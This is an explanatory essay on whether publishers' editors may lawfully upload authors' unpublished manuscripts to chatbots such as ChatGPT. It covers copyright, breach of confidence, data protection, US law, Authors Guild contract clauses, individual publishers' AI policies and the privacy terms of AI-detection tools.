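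An author who wins might receive very little money. A court can base damages on the author's losses or on a reasonable fee for permission, but there is no established market in licences to summarize submissions. It can award more for a flagrant infringement. In the love poem case, the court had to consider whether the claim belonged on the small claims track, and whether to strike it out under the *Jameel* principle, which allows a judge to stop a case when too little is at stake to justify the expense. A publisher would probably make the same argument against a novelist who had lost no sales.

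### Breach of confidence

An author can sue for breach of confidence without having signed anything. The usual test comes from the High Court's decision in *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969). An inventor had shown a company his design for a moped engine, and they discussed making it together but never agreed a contract. The company broke off the talks and produced its own moped, which the inventor believed used his design.

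Mr Justice Megarry held that a person commits a breach of confidence by receiving confidential information in circumstances that create a duty to keep it confidential, then using it without authority to the detriment of the person who supplied it.

An unpublished novel should easily count as confidential. Megarry said something new could be confidential even if it came entirely from public materials, provided someone had applied skill and ingenuity to it. An unpublished thriller with a familiar detective and murder therefore qualifies. *Shy Girl* would not have qualified, because it was already on sale when Wildfire bought it.

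The duty of confidence is almost as easy to establish. Megarry asked whether a reasonable person in the recipient's place would have realized that the information was given in confidence. A recipient who is given valuable information on a businesslike basis, with a shared aim, carries "a heavy burden" in denying the duty. Megarry imagined a bystander asking the inventor and the company whether they should agree that their talks were confidential, and both replying, "But it obviously is." An agent and an editor would presumably say the same about a submission.

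That leaves unauthorized use, where a later ruling helps the author. In the High Court case *Forsters LLP v Zia Uddin* (2025), a law firm had accidentally given about 3,300 documents to a man whose neighbours were suing him. The judge relied on a 2010 Court of Appeal decision, *Imerman v Tchenguiz*, under which someone who receives a document and knows, or ought to know, that it is confidential commits a breach if they "supply copies to a third party" without authority. On that reasoning, the editor commits the breach by uploading the novel, even if nobody at OpenAI ever opens it.

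It is less settled whether a claimant must always show detriment, a question Megarry left open. The Court of Appeal said in *Imerman* that the essence of the right is choosing who sees the information and on what terms. An author whose novel went to OpenAI has lost some of that choice, whether or not a sale fell through. But the author would probably need evidence that the upload had cost them money to win substantial damages.

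The author could also ask for an order to delete copies of the novel. The judge in *Forsters* told Uddin to hand over the documents and delete his copies, while accepting that he couldn't forget what he had read. A similar order against an editor wouldn't remove copies OpenAI had kept for its own reasons.

The inventor in *Coco* failed to get an injunction. Megarry was reluctant to ban the company from using the moped engine design, and suggested that its duty might be to pay for what it used. Payment is a better remedy for that inventor than for a novelist, because he had wanted the company to make the engine and pay him for it, while a novelist doesn't usually want to sell an AI company access to a draft.

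Agents may have trouble suing here too. The In-House Lawyer's *Whose confidential information is it anyway?* describes a judge adding a requirement to Megarry's list, that the person complaining must be the one entitled to the confidence. That is normally the author in the case of the novel. An agent might have a claim over their own pitch if it revealed business secrets.

Creative people have brought claims for misuse of confidential information before, usually over allegedly stolen ideas. RPC's *Court of Appeal rejects claim for misuse of confidential information in TV* describes a failed claim that BSkyB had misused a television format pitched to it. When two programmes are similar, the broadcaster may have reached the same idea independently. If the author can obtain the chat, an editor who uploaded a manuscript cannot offer a similar explanation.

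The publisher's best defence is that giving a document to a supplier who must keep it secret isn't a breach. Fields, a barrister, makes this argument for lawyers in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*. Microsoft Copilot processes a law firm's documents on computers the firm doesn't control, just as a public chatbot would. Fields argues that the difference lies in the contract, and suggests asking whether the provider reserves the right to let a human see the data.

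A personal ChatGPT account fails that test even if the editor has opted out of training, because OpenAI's staff and contractors may still look at content for other reasons. For an enterprise account, the answer depends on the contract the publisher signed. Even if a court doesn't adopt Fields's rule exactly, a judge would want to read that contract.

Fields also rejects the argument that nobody receives an uploaded document because the AI system only turns it into numbers. Researchers have partly reconstructed text from such numbers. A simpler objection applies to ChatGPT, because OpenAI also stores the uploaded file.

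### Whether the novel becomes public

Under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, publishing a book means issuing copies to the public or making the work available to the public through an electronic retrieval system. Uploading a manuscript to a private ChatGPT account does neither. The Act also disregards unauthorized acts, so even posting the whole novel online without permission wouldn't count as publication under the Act.

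Under British copyright law, Barcott was therefore wrong to say that an editor who uploads a novel has "effectively published" it. The author can still truthfully tell the next publisher that the book is unpublished. In libel law, however, showing a statement to one other person can count as publication, which might matter for a memoir that accuses somebody of a crime.

Some judges have nevertheless described chatbots much as Barcott did. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK and R (on the application of Munir) v Secretary of State* (2026), three immigration judges wrote that uploading confidential documents to ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain". An immigration lawyer had used ChatGPT to summarize Home Office decision letters for clients, much as Wise accused editors of doing with novels. According to Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege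 away*, judges already had official guidance to treat anything typed into a public chatbot as "published to all the world".

An author should be wary of relying on the judges' remark. Taken literally, it would show that the editor had done something serious, but it would also mean that the upload had put the manuscript in the public domain, where it would no longer be confidential.

The remark that uploading a document to ChatGPT puts it in the public domain is probably wrong. The hearings were mainly about false legal citations, and Fields points out that nobody argued the confidentiality question or gave evidence about how ChatGPT works. The High Court doesn't have to follow the remark, as Osborne Clarke also notes. A stranger can't look up another user's upload, so "public domain" is a poor description. The documents in *Forsters* remained confidential even though the firm's opponent had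 read some of them.

The tribunal's concern was legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients and depends on confidentiality. Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, made a similar connection in a speech in April 2026, according to Capital Law's *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege*. Novelists have no such privilege, but the ruling is useful to them because the judges regarded a professional's upload of someone else's document as a breach of confidentiality, without asking whether ChatGPT had repeated any of it.

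### Authors' details and memoirs

Data protection law covers information about identifiable living people, which the agent's pitch and the manuscript's title page normally contain. Because the plot of a novel about invented people usually contains no such information, an editor could avoid most of the data protection problem by removing the title page and leaving out the pitch. That wouldn't help with copyright or confidence, which protect the text itself.

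In *Editing companies are stealing unpublished research to train their AI*, Blackwell and Swenson-Wright (2024) complained that editing firms trained AI on researchers' manuscripts. They found the same gap in the law, since personal data protections didn't prohibit the use of anonymized work. Most of the firms had obtained permission in their small print, but a novelist whose editor uses ChatGPT hasn't agreed even to that.

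Under the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, a publisher needs a lawful reason to use people's personal data and must tell them how it uses that data. The most likely reason is a legitimate interest in assessing submissions. That would justify keeping an author's email address, but sending the address to OpenAI doesn't help an editor judge the book. Authors can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, though the amount would probably be small for an email address and a short biography. Uploading the secret real name behind a pseudonym is more serious, because a leak could do permanent harm.

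Memoirs are much riskier because the UK GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, sex life and religious belief. If the book describes the religion of the author's sister, she could bring a claim, although she has no rights in the book. The author's permission for the upload wouldn't necessarily count as hers.

Publishers have a partial exemption for literary work, without which memoirs would be almost impossible to publish. It applies when they handle the data with a view to publication, reasonably believe that publishing would be in the public interest, and reasonably believe that obeying a particular rule would be incompatible with the literary purpose. An editor could read a memoir and discuss it with colleagues under this exemption. It would be harder to justify uploading the memoir to a personal ChatGPT account, because the publisher would have to argue that it couldn't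 have assessed the book without doing so.

In *Use of open source AI in the spotlight* (Evans), a lawyer at the firm Knights warns that copying and pasting can become a data breach. The immigration lawyer in *Munir* admitted to such a breach. The Upper Tribunal said that anyone who uploads confidential documents this way should be referred to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The tribunal was addressing lawyers, but publishers answer to the same regulator.

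The author or the sister might also sue for misuse of private information. A court would ask whether the claimant could reasonably expect privacy, then weigh that against the publisher's freedom of expression. Unlike the sister, the author had planned to publish the material, which weakens their claim except for any passages they meant to cut. The publisher would reply that nobody had read the text, and damages might be low if that was true.

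The Society of Authors, quoted by Blackwell and Swenson-Wright, also lists authors' moral rights among the legal problems with AI. Moral rights include the right to be named as the author and the right to object to damaging changes. A private summary is unlikely to violate either.

### American law

American copyright owners also control the copying of their work, so an editor in New York who uploads a novel needs permission or a defence. The American defence of fair use is more flexible than fair dealing because it isn't limited to a fixed list of purposes. A court considers why the editor copied the work, what kind of work it is, how much the editor took and what effect the copying had on the market for it.

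Unpublished books have extra protection. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, which had printed about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's forthcoming memoir. *Time*, which had agreed to pay for an early extract, then cancelled. The court gave great weight to the author's right to decide when a work first appears. Congress later made clear that fair use can still apply to unpublished works.

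An editor who uploads a whole novel copies far more than *The Nation* did, and for a commercial purpose. But the editor doesn't show the novel to the public, and a summary for an acquisitions meeting doesn't replace the book. Unless the author lost a deal because of the upload, the outcome is uncertain. The Guild's "may" therefore describes American law better than Barcott's flat accusation.

Authors may also struggle to recover damages. Under American law, an author can claim statutory damages without proving a loss, but generally only if they registered the copyright before the infringement began. Few novelists are likely to register a manuscript before sending it to editors. Without that registration, they would have to prove what the upload cost them or what the publisher gained from it.

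The Guild's other suggestion, that uploading a manuscript violates the right of privacy, looks weaker. In most states, a claim for revealing private facts requires that the defendant publicized them widely, and sending a file to one company rarely meets that requirement. The author might do better to argue that the publisher broke an unspoken agreement to keep the manuscript confidential.

An American ruling on chatbots and confidentiality may also mislead authors. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with a public AI tool weren't privileged. Freshfields reports that the defendant had used the tool to write memoranda about his legal strategy. According to Fields, one of the judge's reasons was that the privacy policy allowed the platform to disclose what users entered. The defendant had accepted that policy for his own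 material, but a novelist whose editor uploads a manuscript hasn't agreed to it.

### Rulings about AI training

The best-known AI copyright cases concern companies that trained models on other people's work. In June 2025, federal judges in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training on the authors' books was fair use on the facts before them. Those books were already published, and neither judge had to consider an editor who put a confidential manuscript into a chatbot.

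The leading English case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, doesn't settle the question either. In November 2025 the High Court held that an image-generating model wasn't an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it didn't store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training. OpenAI does store a manuscript that an editor uploads, and the author could sue over that copy even if no model was trained on it.

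The editor's liability and OpenAI's are therefore separate. Even if a court decided that OpenAI could lawfully train on the novel, the editor would still have copied it without permission. An editor who opted out of training would also have made that copy, although opting out might reduce the harm.

### How an author could find out

The lack of a case on these facts doesn't mean that uploads are lawful. Few authors would learn that their manuscript had been uploaded, and those who did might hesitate to sue a company they hoped would buy their next book.

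Under British data protection law, anyone can ask a publisher for the personal data it holds about them, normally for free. If an editor typed an author's name into the company's AI tool, the publisher's reply should mention it, unless an exemption applies. But the publisher may not know about a chat in the editor's personal account.

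## What contracts and publishers' rules require

An author who doesn't want to depend on a court can ask the publisher for a written promise. The best-known wording, from the Authors Guild, would bar a publisher from putting a book into a public chatbot without permission. But the promise is part of the publishing contract, which is signed only after editors have read the manuscript, and editors who reject the book never sign it.

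### The Authors Guild's two versions

On 16 April 2026, two weeks after The Bookseller's report, the Authors Guild (2026) told editors, agents and others with access to authors' work to get written permission before giving it to a consumer chatbot. It said that anyone using such a chatbot should also opt out of training. It also said that publishers should make sure manuscripts in their internal systems don't become training data, and should use AI in editing only to check basic spelling and grammar. The Guild recommended a matching model clause, which it revised and split in two on 22 April.

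| | 16 April | 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading to consumer-facing AI | Only with the author's written permission | Only with written permission, or as the contract otherwise allows |
| Training, once the author has given permission | The publisher must use "guardrails" to prevent it | The publisher must ensure that no third-party AI company does it, for example by opting out |
| Editing with AI | None, apart from basic spelling and grammar checks | No substantial editing, apart from basic spelling and grammar checks |
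| Changes the publisher proposes to text or art | The publisher promises that AI didn't create them | No promise |

The new wording on training is clearer because it replaces "guardrails", which could mean almost anything, with an opt-out, which is a setting somebody can check. But the same sentence adds an exception for whatever else the contract permits the publisher to do, and that exception could be large.

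The changes on editing mostly favour publishers. Read literally, the first version stopped an editor from asking a chatbot to shorten a single sentence. Its promise about proposed changes was also awkward, because the same clause allowed grammar checkers, and modern ones use AI to propose changes. But with that promise deleted, an editor could have a chatbot write the editorial letter that tells the author what to revise, and the publisher could argue that making suggestions isn't editing. The first version would have prohibited this if the letter included new wording for the book.

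In its statement, the Guild calls on publishers to get permission before staff upload work to "any AI", but its contract clause covers only consumer-facing systems. Holloway, in *Authors Guild Issues AI Contract Clause*, a news summary for the Alliance of Independent Authors, took the statement to mean that consent matters even when a tool isn't consumer-facing. That is a fair reading of the statement, but the clause would not protect an author whose work was uploaded to other kinds of systems.

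### What the upload clause covers

The clause binds the publisher and so, in practice, its employees when they are doing their jobs. It is less clear whether the clause covers freelance copy editors or outside publicists, because it doesn't mention contractors. Authors could ask for contractors to be added. The clause doesn't bind the author's own agent, although the Guild addressed its statement to agents too. An author worried about that would need a similar promise in the agency agreement.

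The clause protects "the Work" and the author's personal information. In a publishing contract, the Work is normally the book being sold, so a proposal for the author's next novel may not count. The clause also refers only to uploading, while the Guild's statement warns against prompting a chatbot with an author's work as well. Pasting in a chapter presumably counts as uploading part of the book, but typing a two-sentence description of the plot doesn't.

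Most disputes would probably be about what "consumer-facing" means, since the Guild doesn't define it. A free ChatGPT account clearly counts as consumer-facing. A personal account with training turned off should count too, because opting out changes what OpenAI may do with the text but doesn't make the account a company tool. ChatGPT Enterprise probably doesn't count.

The Guild itself describes the clause somewhat differently. The clause's heading refers to "Commercial AI", which would include ChatGPT Enterprise. A Guild press release describes a ban on uploading manuscripts to "AI platforms that train on the works", which might not cover a personal account whose owner has opted out of training. An author and a publisher could avoid the argument by listing the permitted tools in the contract.

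The clause gives summaries, assessments and marketing copy only as examples of forbidden purposes, so an editor who asked for comparison titles instead would still break the ban. The author's written permission or another term in the same contract lifts it. The clause doesn't require the publisher to name the tool, so an author asked for permission would be wise to find out which one the publisher means.

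The April revision also limited the ban on training to "third-party" AI companies. Some publishers belong to groups that also own an AI company. Pan Macmillan, for example, works with CHAPTR, which is wholly owned by its parent, the Holtzbrinck group. Training by a sister company might not break the upload clause, so an author would need the Guild's separate clause reserving all training rights.

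The upload clause doesn't require the publisher to tell the author about a breach, delete the copies or pay a fixed sum. An author would have to rely on ordinary contract law, and proving a loss would be about as hard as in a copyright suit. The clause could be extended to require the publisher to report any upload within, say, seven days, which would be more useful to most authors than a right to damages they would never claim.

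### Summaries on the publisher's own system

The upload clause is one of several the Authors Guild recommends. The first is more general: the author keeps all rights to use the book for training AI or in "any AI outputs". A chatbot's plot summary is an AI output, so under this clause alone the publisher would need permission to make one, even on its own system.

The same sentence then undoes most of that by allowing the publisher to use the book, without asking, in internal AI tools that are part of its normal operations. The Guild tells authors they will probably have to allow this, because many publishers already use such tools in marketing, sales and distribution. It advises them to keep the exception "well-cabined".

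However, the clause doesn't limit its exception very well. The press release calls the exception narrow and describes it as covering routine marketing, advertising and searchability, but the clause introduces those uses with "including but not limited to". A publisher could reasonably argue that summarizing a novel for its sales team is a normal internal operation. If the author wants to limit the exception to marketing, the contract should drop "but not limited to" and list the uses it allows.

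Publishers have been putting similar permissions into their contracts. Penguin Random House added one in 2024, according to Friedman, who cites the trade news service Publishers Marketplace. It lets the publisher use the book with AI tools in its normal operations, but not to generate new published works in the book's style. Recent contracts at Knopf, a Penguin Random House imprint, contain a version that zonamotel quotes. It covers only "Publisher-controlled" tools and gives indexing, search terms and book club questions as examples of permitted uses.

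The phrase "AI-powered tools and technologies utilized in the normal course" appears in the Guild's clause and in both publishers' versions. The Guild may have borrowed it to make its clause easier for publishers to accept. Either way, authors' and publishers' lawyers are closer to agreement about internal tools than the public argument about AI suggests.

None of these clauses mentions a summary on ChatGPT Enterprise by name, so the following is an interpretation:

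| Clause | Summary on an editor's personal ChatGPT account | Summary on ChatGPT Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild, upload clause | Forbidden without written permission | Probably not covered |
| Authors Guild, general clause | Probably forbidden, because the tool isn't internal | Probably allowed |
| Knopf, quoted by zonamotel | Not allowed by this clause | Probably allowed |
| Penguin Random House in 2024, quoted by Friedman | Open to argument | Probably allowed |

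People could disagree about whether an enterprise tool is "internal" or "publisher-controlled". The publisher controls who has an account and how long files stay, but OpenAI owns the model and the computers. A strict author could insist on software that runs on the publisher's own machines. Most publishers would probably refuse, since they already keep email and contracts on other companies' servers.

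Penguin Random House's 2024 wording could also undo the Guild's ban if a contract contained both. The Guild's upload clause makes an exception for anything the contract allows elsewhere, and the 2024 wording allows AI tools in the publisher's normal operations without requiring that the publisher control them. A publisher whose staff routinely used consumer chatbots could claim that the exception covered this use. The Knopf wording is safer for the author because it allows only tools the publisher controls.

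Friedman doesn't know whether Penguin Random House's wording means publishers now feel free to summarize authors' work with AI, but can imagine them reasonably wanting to. An author who objects to any AI summary, however secure the system, therefore needs a stronger clause than the Guild's. According to Bot Mutiny, one agent told WIRED about contracts providing that "this material can't be run through an LLM". Such a clause would cover enterprise tools and, taken literally, might also cover AI features built into ordinary office software, so a publisher could break it by accident.

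### One novel and twelve publishers

All of these clauses apply to a book the publisher has agreed to buy. Suppose an agent sends a novel to twelve publishers on 1 March. Within two weeks, editors at three of them upload it to ChatGPT through their personal accounts. One of the three makes an offer in April and signs a contract containing the Guild's upload clause on 1 June. The other eleven publishers decline.

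The clause covers none of the three uploads. Two happened at publishers that never signed anything. The third happened in March at the publisher that bought the book, but the clause saying it "shall not upload" the book applies only from June. Eleven other publishers still have the manuscript after that date, and their editors can upload it without breaking a contract with the author. If all twelve had declined the book, the author would have no contractual protection, even though an unsold novel most needs to stay confidential for another round of submissions.

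The clause is still useful because the buyer keeps handling the text for a year or more, through edits, sales presentations and publicity, and dozens of people may open the file. An agent could also ask the buyer to confirm in the contract that nobody there had already put the manuscript into a consumer chatbot. The buyer would then have to ask its editor before signing. That would deal with one of the three uploads in the example, and the agent would need another arrangement for the other two.

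### Promises an agent can get before a sale

An agent has four main ways to protect a manuscript before anyone buys it, though one of them doesn't exist yet in British trade publishing.

| Method | Which of the twelve publishers it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A notice in the covering email | All twelve | The editor hasn't agreed to it |
| A confidentiality agreement | Those that sign | It takes time, and an editor may simply read another book |
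| An industry code | Those that adopt it | Somebody has to write it and enforce it |
| The publisher's own policy | Those that have one | The publisher can change it, and the author usually can't sue over it |

Agents can start with the notice, because it is easy to add and undercuts any claim of implied permission. The agent might write, "Please don't put any part of this manuscript into an AI tool without our written permission." The same sentence should go on the title page, because colleagues often get the file without the covering email.

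A ban on any AI tool could cover the program that receives the agent's email, since Hachette Book Group's *Author AI FAQ* (2025) lists AI features in Outlook, Teams and Word among the office tools the American company may use. A ban on chatbots and on AI-written summaries or assessments would be easier to obey. It would also cover enterprise tools, if the agent wants that.

A confidentiality agreement commits the publisher to an actual promise, which could name the people allowed to read the file and require its deletion after a rejection. Negotiating twelve agreements for a first novel is hardly realistic, and an editor with forty other submissions has little reason to wait for the lawyers. But a large agency could negotiate one agreement with each publishing group, covering everything it submits. Curtis Brown could probably get such an agreement because publishers want its authors, but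 a two-person agency might not.

The best argument for an industry code is that it would give a small agency's debut novelist the same protection as a bestselling author. It could require publishers to get written permission before using consumer chatbots on submissions, and to tell agents whether they use enterprise tools. Each agency's rights team would also no longer have to negotiate its own wording, which Clare Alexander described as difficult. But a code needs some penalty, and trade bodies are usually reluctant to discipline the companies that fund them.

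The law may help an author who has none of these. Friedman (2026), in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, sees no clear legal standard for suing unless the other party has signed a contract forbidding the upload. That is too pessimistic for England, where a duty of confidence doesn't need a contract. But Friedman also doubts that a lawsuit would be worth the time and money, which is probably right in England too.

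### What the biggest publishers allow

Friedman advises reading the publisher's policy or, if there isn't one, asking the publisher. Policies vary a good deal, and most of the public ones don't directly address submissions.

Hachette Book Group has the clearest ban. Its employees and contractors may not put content from authors, illustrators or other third parties into large public models that train on what users enter. This presumably covers manuscripts the company hasn't bought. Private tools need approval from the legal and security teams and from an AI working group, which also has to agree that the tool is useful to authors. When Hachette last updated this guidance, in March 2025, it had not authorized any generative AI tool for company-wide use.

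The ban may not cover an editor who has turned off training, since the editor could argue that the account no longer "trains" on the manuscript. Hachette would presumably still object to the use of a tool nobody there had reviewed, but a simple ban on unapproved tools would be easier to follow.

Hachette Book Group also gives authors much the same warning that Gordon Wise gave editors. Authors may put their own books into a public model, but the publisher reminds them that some systems share what users enter or are vulnerable to hacking. It also tells them never to enter the company's confidential information, such as sales figures or strategic plans.

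The company's examples of approved uses include finding comparison titles in its own catalogue and identifying AI-written submissions. Summarizing a novel for an acquisitions meeting isn't among them, but the list isn't meant to be complete.

Hachette UK's *Our Position on AI* encourages "responsible experimentation" with operational uses and opposes machine creativity. It doesn't mention submissions or chatbots. The company promises to keep following industry standards, but the industry has no standard on uploading manuscripts.

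According to Bot Mutiny, Wibke Grutjen, Simon & Schuster's chief marketing and communications officer, told WIRED that the company prohibits any AI tool it hasn't "vetted and approved". Editors therefore can't use personal ChatGPT accounts unless the company has approved them. Staff in every department can use a few enterprise tools, though they don't have to. Grutjen's statement doesn't make clear whether they may use those tools on submissions. Employees say the company encouraged staff to find uses for AI in 2024 by offering a $10,000 prize for the best one.

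The only evidence of HarperCollins's rule is an anonymous source, who told WIRED that the company's lawyers had refused to let editors use an open-loop tool. If the account is accurate, the rule bans exactly what Wise complained about, but an agent can't rely on it because HarperCollins hasn't confirmed it.

Penguin Random House relies more on approved tools. Its American staff have had an internal version of ChatGPT since 2024, and its contracts allow AI in normal operations. Penguin Random House UK's *Penguin’s approach to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the company as both enthusiastic about the technology and mindful of the risk. Its first principle is to champion human creativity, which doesn't settle whether an editor may upload a manuscript. The UK company's *Response to Consultation Copyright and AI* mentions older uses of machine learning, such as forecasting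 sales and managing stock.

Pan Macmillan is the most open of the big British publishers about using AI for summaries. It says it uses "secure, enterprise-grade" AI tools for tasks that include document review and summarization, and promises that its providers don't train public models on its copyright material or confidential data. A submission isn't Pan Macmillan's copyright material, but it ought to count as confidential data. Agents who read this disclosure can ask whether the documents include submissions before they send a novel. If they don't ask, they may find it harder to object later to a summary made with an enterprise tool.

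Bloomsbury's *AI Policy for Authors and Illustrators* (2025) makes a similar distinction for authors, who may use AI to help edit their text only on a private system. It would be odd to let editors put manuscripts into a public chatbot to save reading time when authors may not do so to edit their own work.

The position of each company can be set out briefly:

| Publisher | Stated ban | Approved tools | Public rule on AI summaries of submissions |
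|---|---|---|---|
| Hachette Book Group (US) | Third-party content in public models that train on it | Private tools, after review | None specific |
| Hachette UK | None on uploads | Encourages operational experiments | None |
| HarperCollins | Reported by an anonymous source, not confirmed | Claude, ChatGPT and Jasper licences, according to staff | None known |
| Simon & Schuster | Any tool it hasn't approved | A few enterprise tools | None known |
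| Penguin Random House (US) | None known on uploads | Internal ChatGPT | None known |
| Pan Macmillan | Providers may not train public models on its confidential data | Enterprise tools, including for summaries | None specific |

A company with a gap in the last column may still have a rule. The Bookseller reported that several of the largest British groups have issued guidance to their staff, and it may be stricter than what they tell the public. But agents can't hold a publisher to guidance they have never seen. These companies could easily publish one sentence about submissions.

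Bans also work better when staff have an alternative. Friedman argues that publishers should provide closed systems designed for their needs if they want to stop unsanctioned use. This seems right for preventing leaks, because an editor who can get a summary from a company tool has less reason to open a personal account.

### Academic publishers' bans

Academic publishers show that a clear rule is easy to write. Elsevier's *The use of generative AI and AI-assisted technologies in the editing process*, in its July 2024 wording, tells book editors not to upload a manuscript "or any part thereof" into a generative AI tool. They may not upload their letters about it, even to improve the English, or use AI to help evaluate the work, because the tool could reach incorrect or biased conclusions.

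That last rule applies however secure the tool is, so it also addresses Wise's complaint about editors who don't really "read". Elsevier adds that it has in-house and licensed AI tools that respect confidentiality. It doesn't say there which tasks these tools perform, so the ban may be less complete in practice than it appears.

UCL Press, University College London's publisher, says in a policy updated in July 2026 that its editors and peer reviewers "shouldn't upload" proposals or manuscripts into generative AI tools. Its reasons are that reviewers know the author's name, though authors don't know theirs, and that the files may contain email addresses and biographies. Uploading a manuscript with those details removed would still break the rule, which covers the manuscript itself. Unlike Elsevier, UCL Press lets people use AI to improve the language of a review.

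Syracuse University Press goes further than both by forbidding staff and others involved in an evaluation from uploading proposals, manuscripts or reviewers' reports to generative AI tools, "including those licensed for enterprise use". An agent who wanted a total ban could copy that phrase almost unchanged.

These presses had reasons to act that trade publishers mostly lack. They routinely send manuscripts to outside academics, who aren't employees and may never have read the staff handbook, so the presses need to give them written instructions. Their decisions also depend on an expert's own judgement of whether the research is sound. And they don't usually need a sales summary within days because rivals are bidding for the book. But these differences don't explain why a trade publisher couldn't adopt UCL Press's sentence for consumer chatbots, where the case for allowing uploads is weakest.

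### Trade bodies and the take-up of the clauses

British trade bodies seem to have done little about editors putting submissions into chatbots. Neither the Association of Authors' Agents, which represents literary agents, nor the Society of Authors, the writers' trade union, appears to have published a rule or a model clause on the practice. The Publishers Association has an AI Taskforce. Pan Macmillan, a member, describes its work as lobbying the government over AI companies that train on copyrighted books, and mentions no common rule for publishers' own editors.

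The Society of Authors was promoting "Human Authored" labels for books at the fair where Wise heard the rumours. Currier (2026) quotes a Guardian editorial about the labels. They concern how an author wrote a book, so they don't restrict what an editor does with it. Tom Rae, in *Author Editor Relationships in the Age of AI*, suggested that Britain might consider a clause like the Guild's.

There is hardly any evidence that publishers have accepted the Guild's wording. Soon after it appeared, Friedman had not heard whether any agent or author had got it into a contract. The Authors Guild notes that most trade publishers have yet to adopt a framework for AI rights. The best sign of progress is the agent's account to WIRED of adding AI clauses. But the agent didn't name a publisher, and may have meant wording the agency sends out rather than wording publishers have signed.

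Other people who advise authors expect resistance. The Australian Society of Authors acknowledges that some publishers may not want any AI language in contracts, but argues that leaving it out invites later disputes. Bernoff, in *Understanding and applying the Authors Guild recommended AI clauses in publishing contracts*, thinks publishers under stress won't be excited about negotiating AI terms, but urges authors to press them anyway. His best point is that a publisher that has just won an auction wants the book, so its "standard terms" are probably negotiable.

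That helps an author with several offers. A novelist who has waited five months for a single offer is less likely to risk it over a clause about chatbots. Bernoff expects more flexibility from hybrid publishers, which charge authors for their services, but most of their authors don't go through this kind of submission.

Publishers may also accept the upload clause more readily than its reception so far suggests. Hachette Book Group and Simon & Schuster already forbid much of what it would prohibit, and the Guild's general clause does not restrict their internal tools. Agreeing to it would change little for them unless their staff are breaking the existing rules. Some publishers might find the ban on substantial AI editing harder to accept, and an agent could offer to negotiate it separately.

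### How anyone would discover a breach

A contract or policy can be enforced only if somebody can find out that an editor has broken it. Friedman points out that anyone with access to an author's work can put it into an AI tool without disclosing it, and that large companies don't always know what thousands of employees are doing. The publisher has a better chance than the author of finding out. If the editor used an enterprise account, an administrator may be able to see the upload. If the editor used a personal account, the publisher would probably need records from the work computer or network, and there may be none if the editor used a laptop at home.

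Closer monitoring also has drawbacks. Bot Mutiny reports that Simon & Schuster employees organized an open letter against Skan AI, software that analyses how people work, because they feared surveillance and thought the company might use it to replace them. The chief executive replied that the company had explored the software but not decided to use it. Similar software could probably reveal which editors were pasting manuscripts into chatbots. Agents might welcome that, but few editors would want all their reading recorded to reassure agents.

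Authors sometimes notice AI use because of its mistakes, such as the invented quotations that The A.V. Club mentions. A rejection letter that praises a scene the novel doesn't contain would be a similar clue, but not proof, since a tired editor can also confuse two manuscripts. Authors wouldn't have this clue if the chatbot got the plot right.

Friedman suggests a simpler test for authors who suspect that a hired editor used AI to write feedback: a long conversation with the editor about the book. Someone who hasn't read it will have trouble keeping up. This would work well with a publisher that makes an offer, because agents usually arrange for the author to talk to the editor before accepting. It won't help with the eleven publishers that decline, since nobody arranges a call about a rejection. It also won't detect an editor who read every page and then uploaded the book to save time on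 the report.

Agents have long traced leaks by making a small change in each copy, such as the name of a minor character's dog. If a pirated copy appears online, the dog's name shows which publisher it came from. Most uploads to ChatGPT never produce a public copy, so this method would miss nearly all of them.

Some breaches come out because a colleague talks, as WIRED's sources did, or because the publisher acts on the software's output, as in the Cornerstone case that Friedman describes. An author can't plan for either.

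The Guild's clauses require an author to disclose any AI-generated text in the manuscript, but they do little to help an agent learn of an upload because they don't require a publisher to disclose when it has used AI on the book. Hachette Book Group similarly asks authors for a summary of how they used AI in writing the text. Before there is a contract, an agent could ask every editor who replies to a submission whether anyone put the manuscript into an AI tool and, if so, which one. Some editors might lie, but giving a false answer in writing is much riskier for an editor than uploading a manuscript when nobody asks about it.

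## Checking manuscripts with AI detectors

Some publishers now run submissions through an AI detector, so an editor could truthfully tell an agent that nobody had put a novel into ChatGPT after sending the whole text to another AI company. Friedman reports that agents and publishers largely use Pangram, the software that flagged *Shy Girl*. Pangram makes stronger promises about the text it receives than OpenAI does for personal ChatGPT accounts, and its results seem to be right far more often than wrong. But an author could lose several book deals over one wrong result, and may not know that anybody is checking.

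### How a detector scores a novel

As with a chatbot, the editor uploads the manuscript or pastes it in, and the text goes to the company's servers. A classifier then sorts the text into a category but, unlike a chatbot, doesn't write a reply. Pangram trained its classifier on millions of AI-generated documents so that it would recognize their style. The classifier also needs human writing for contrast. Pangram's 2024 technical report describes having a language model imitate each human text at a similar length and on the same subject, so that the classifier learns differences in style, not subject.

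Unlike a plagiarism checker, an AI detector can't show an editor the source of a copied passage, so the editor can only trust the result or reread the passage and judge it by how it sounds.

Pangram labels text as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated and highlights the sentences behind each result, according to Hackceleration's *Pangram Review 2026* (2026). *Pangram Labs Review* (2026) lists four levels for the version released in December 2025, apparently because it divides AI assistance into lighter and heavier use.

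Results can vary from passage to passage in a novel. In Friedman's example, Pangram might label the first seven paragraphs of a chapter human, the next 18 AI-written and the last one human again. An overall figure, like the 78 percent for *Shy Girl*, is an estimate of how much of the text is AI-generated, not the probability that the author cheated.

### What Pangram does with the text

Pangram's co-founder Emi (2025), in *Pangram's Commitment to Data Privacy*, sets out the company's rules in plain English. They compare with those of a personal ChatGPT account as follows:

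| | Personal ChatGPT account, training allowed | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company store the text? | Yes | Yes, so that the user can see past results |
| How long does it stay? | Until the editor deletes it | Until the editor deletes it, or up to 30 days after the account closes |
| May the company train on it? | Yes | No |
| Who else may see it? | OpenAI staff and contractors, for four reasons | No other users; outside providers process it under privacy agreements |

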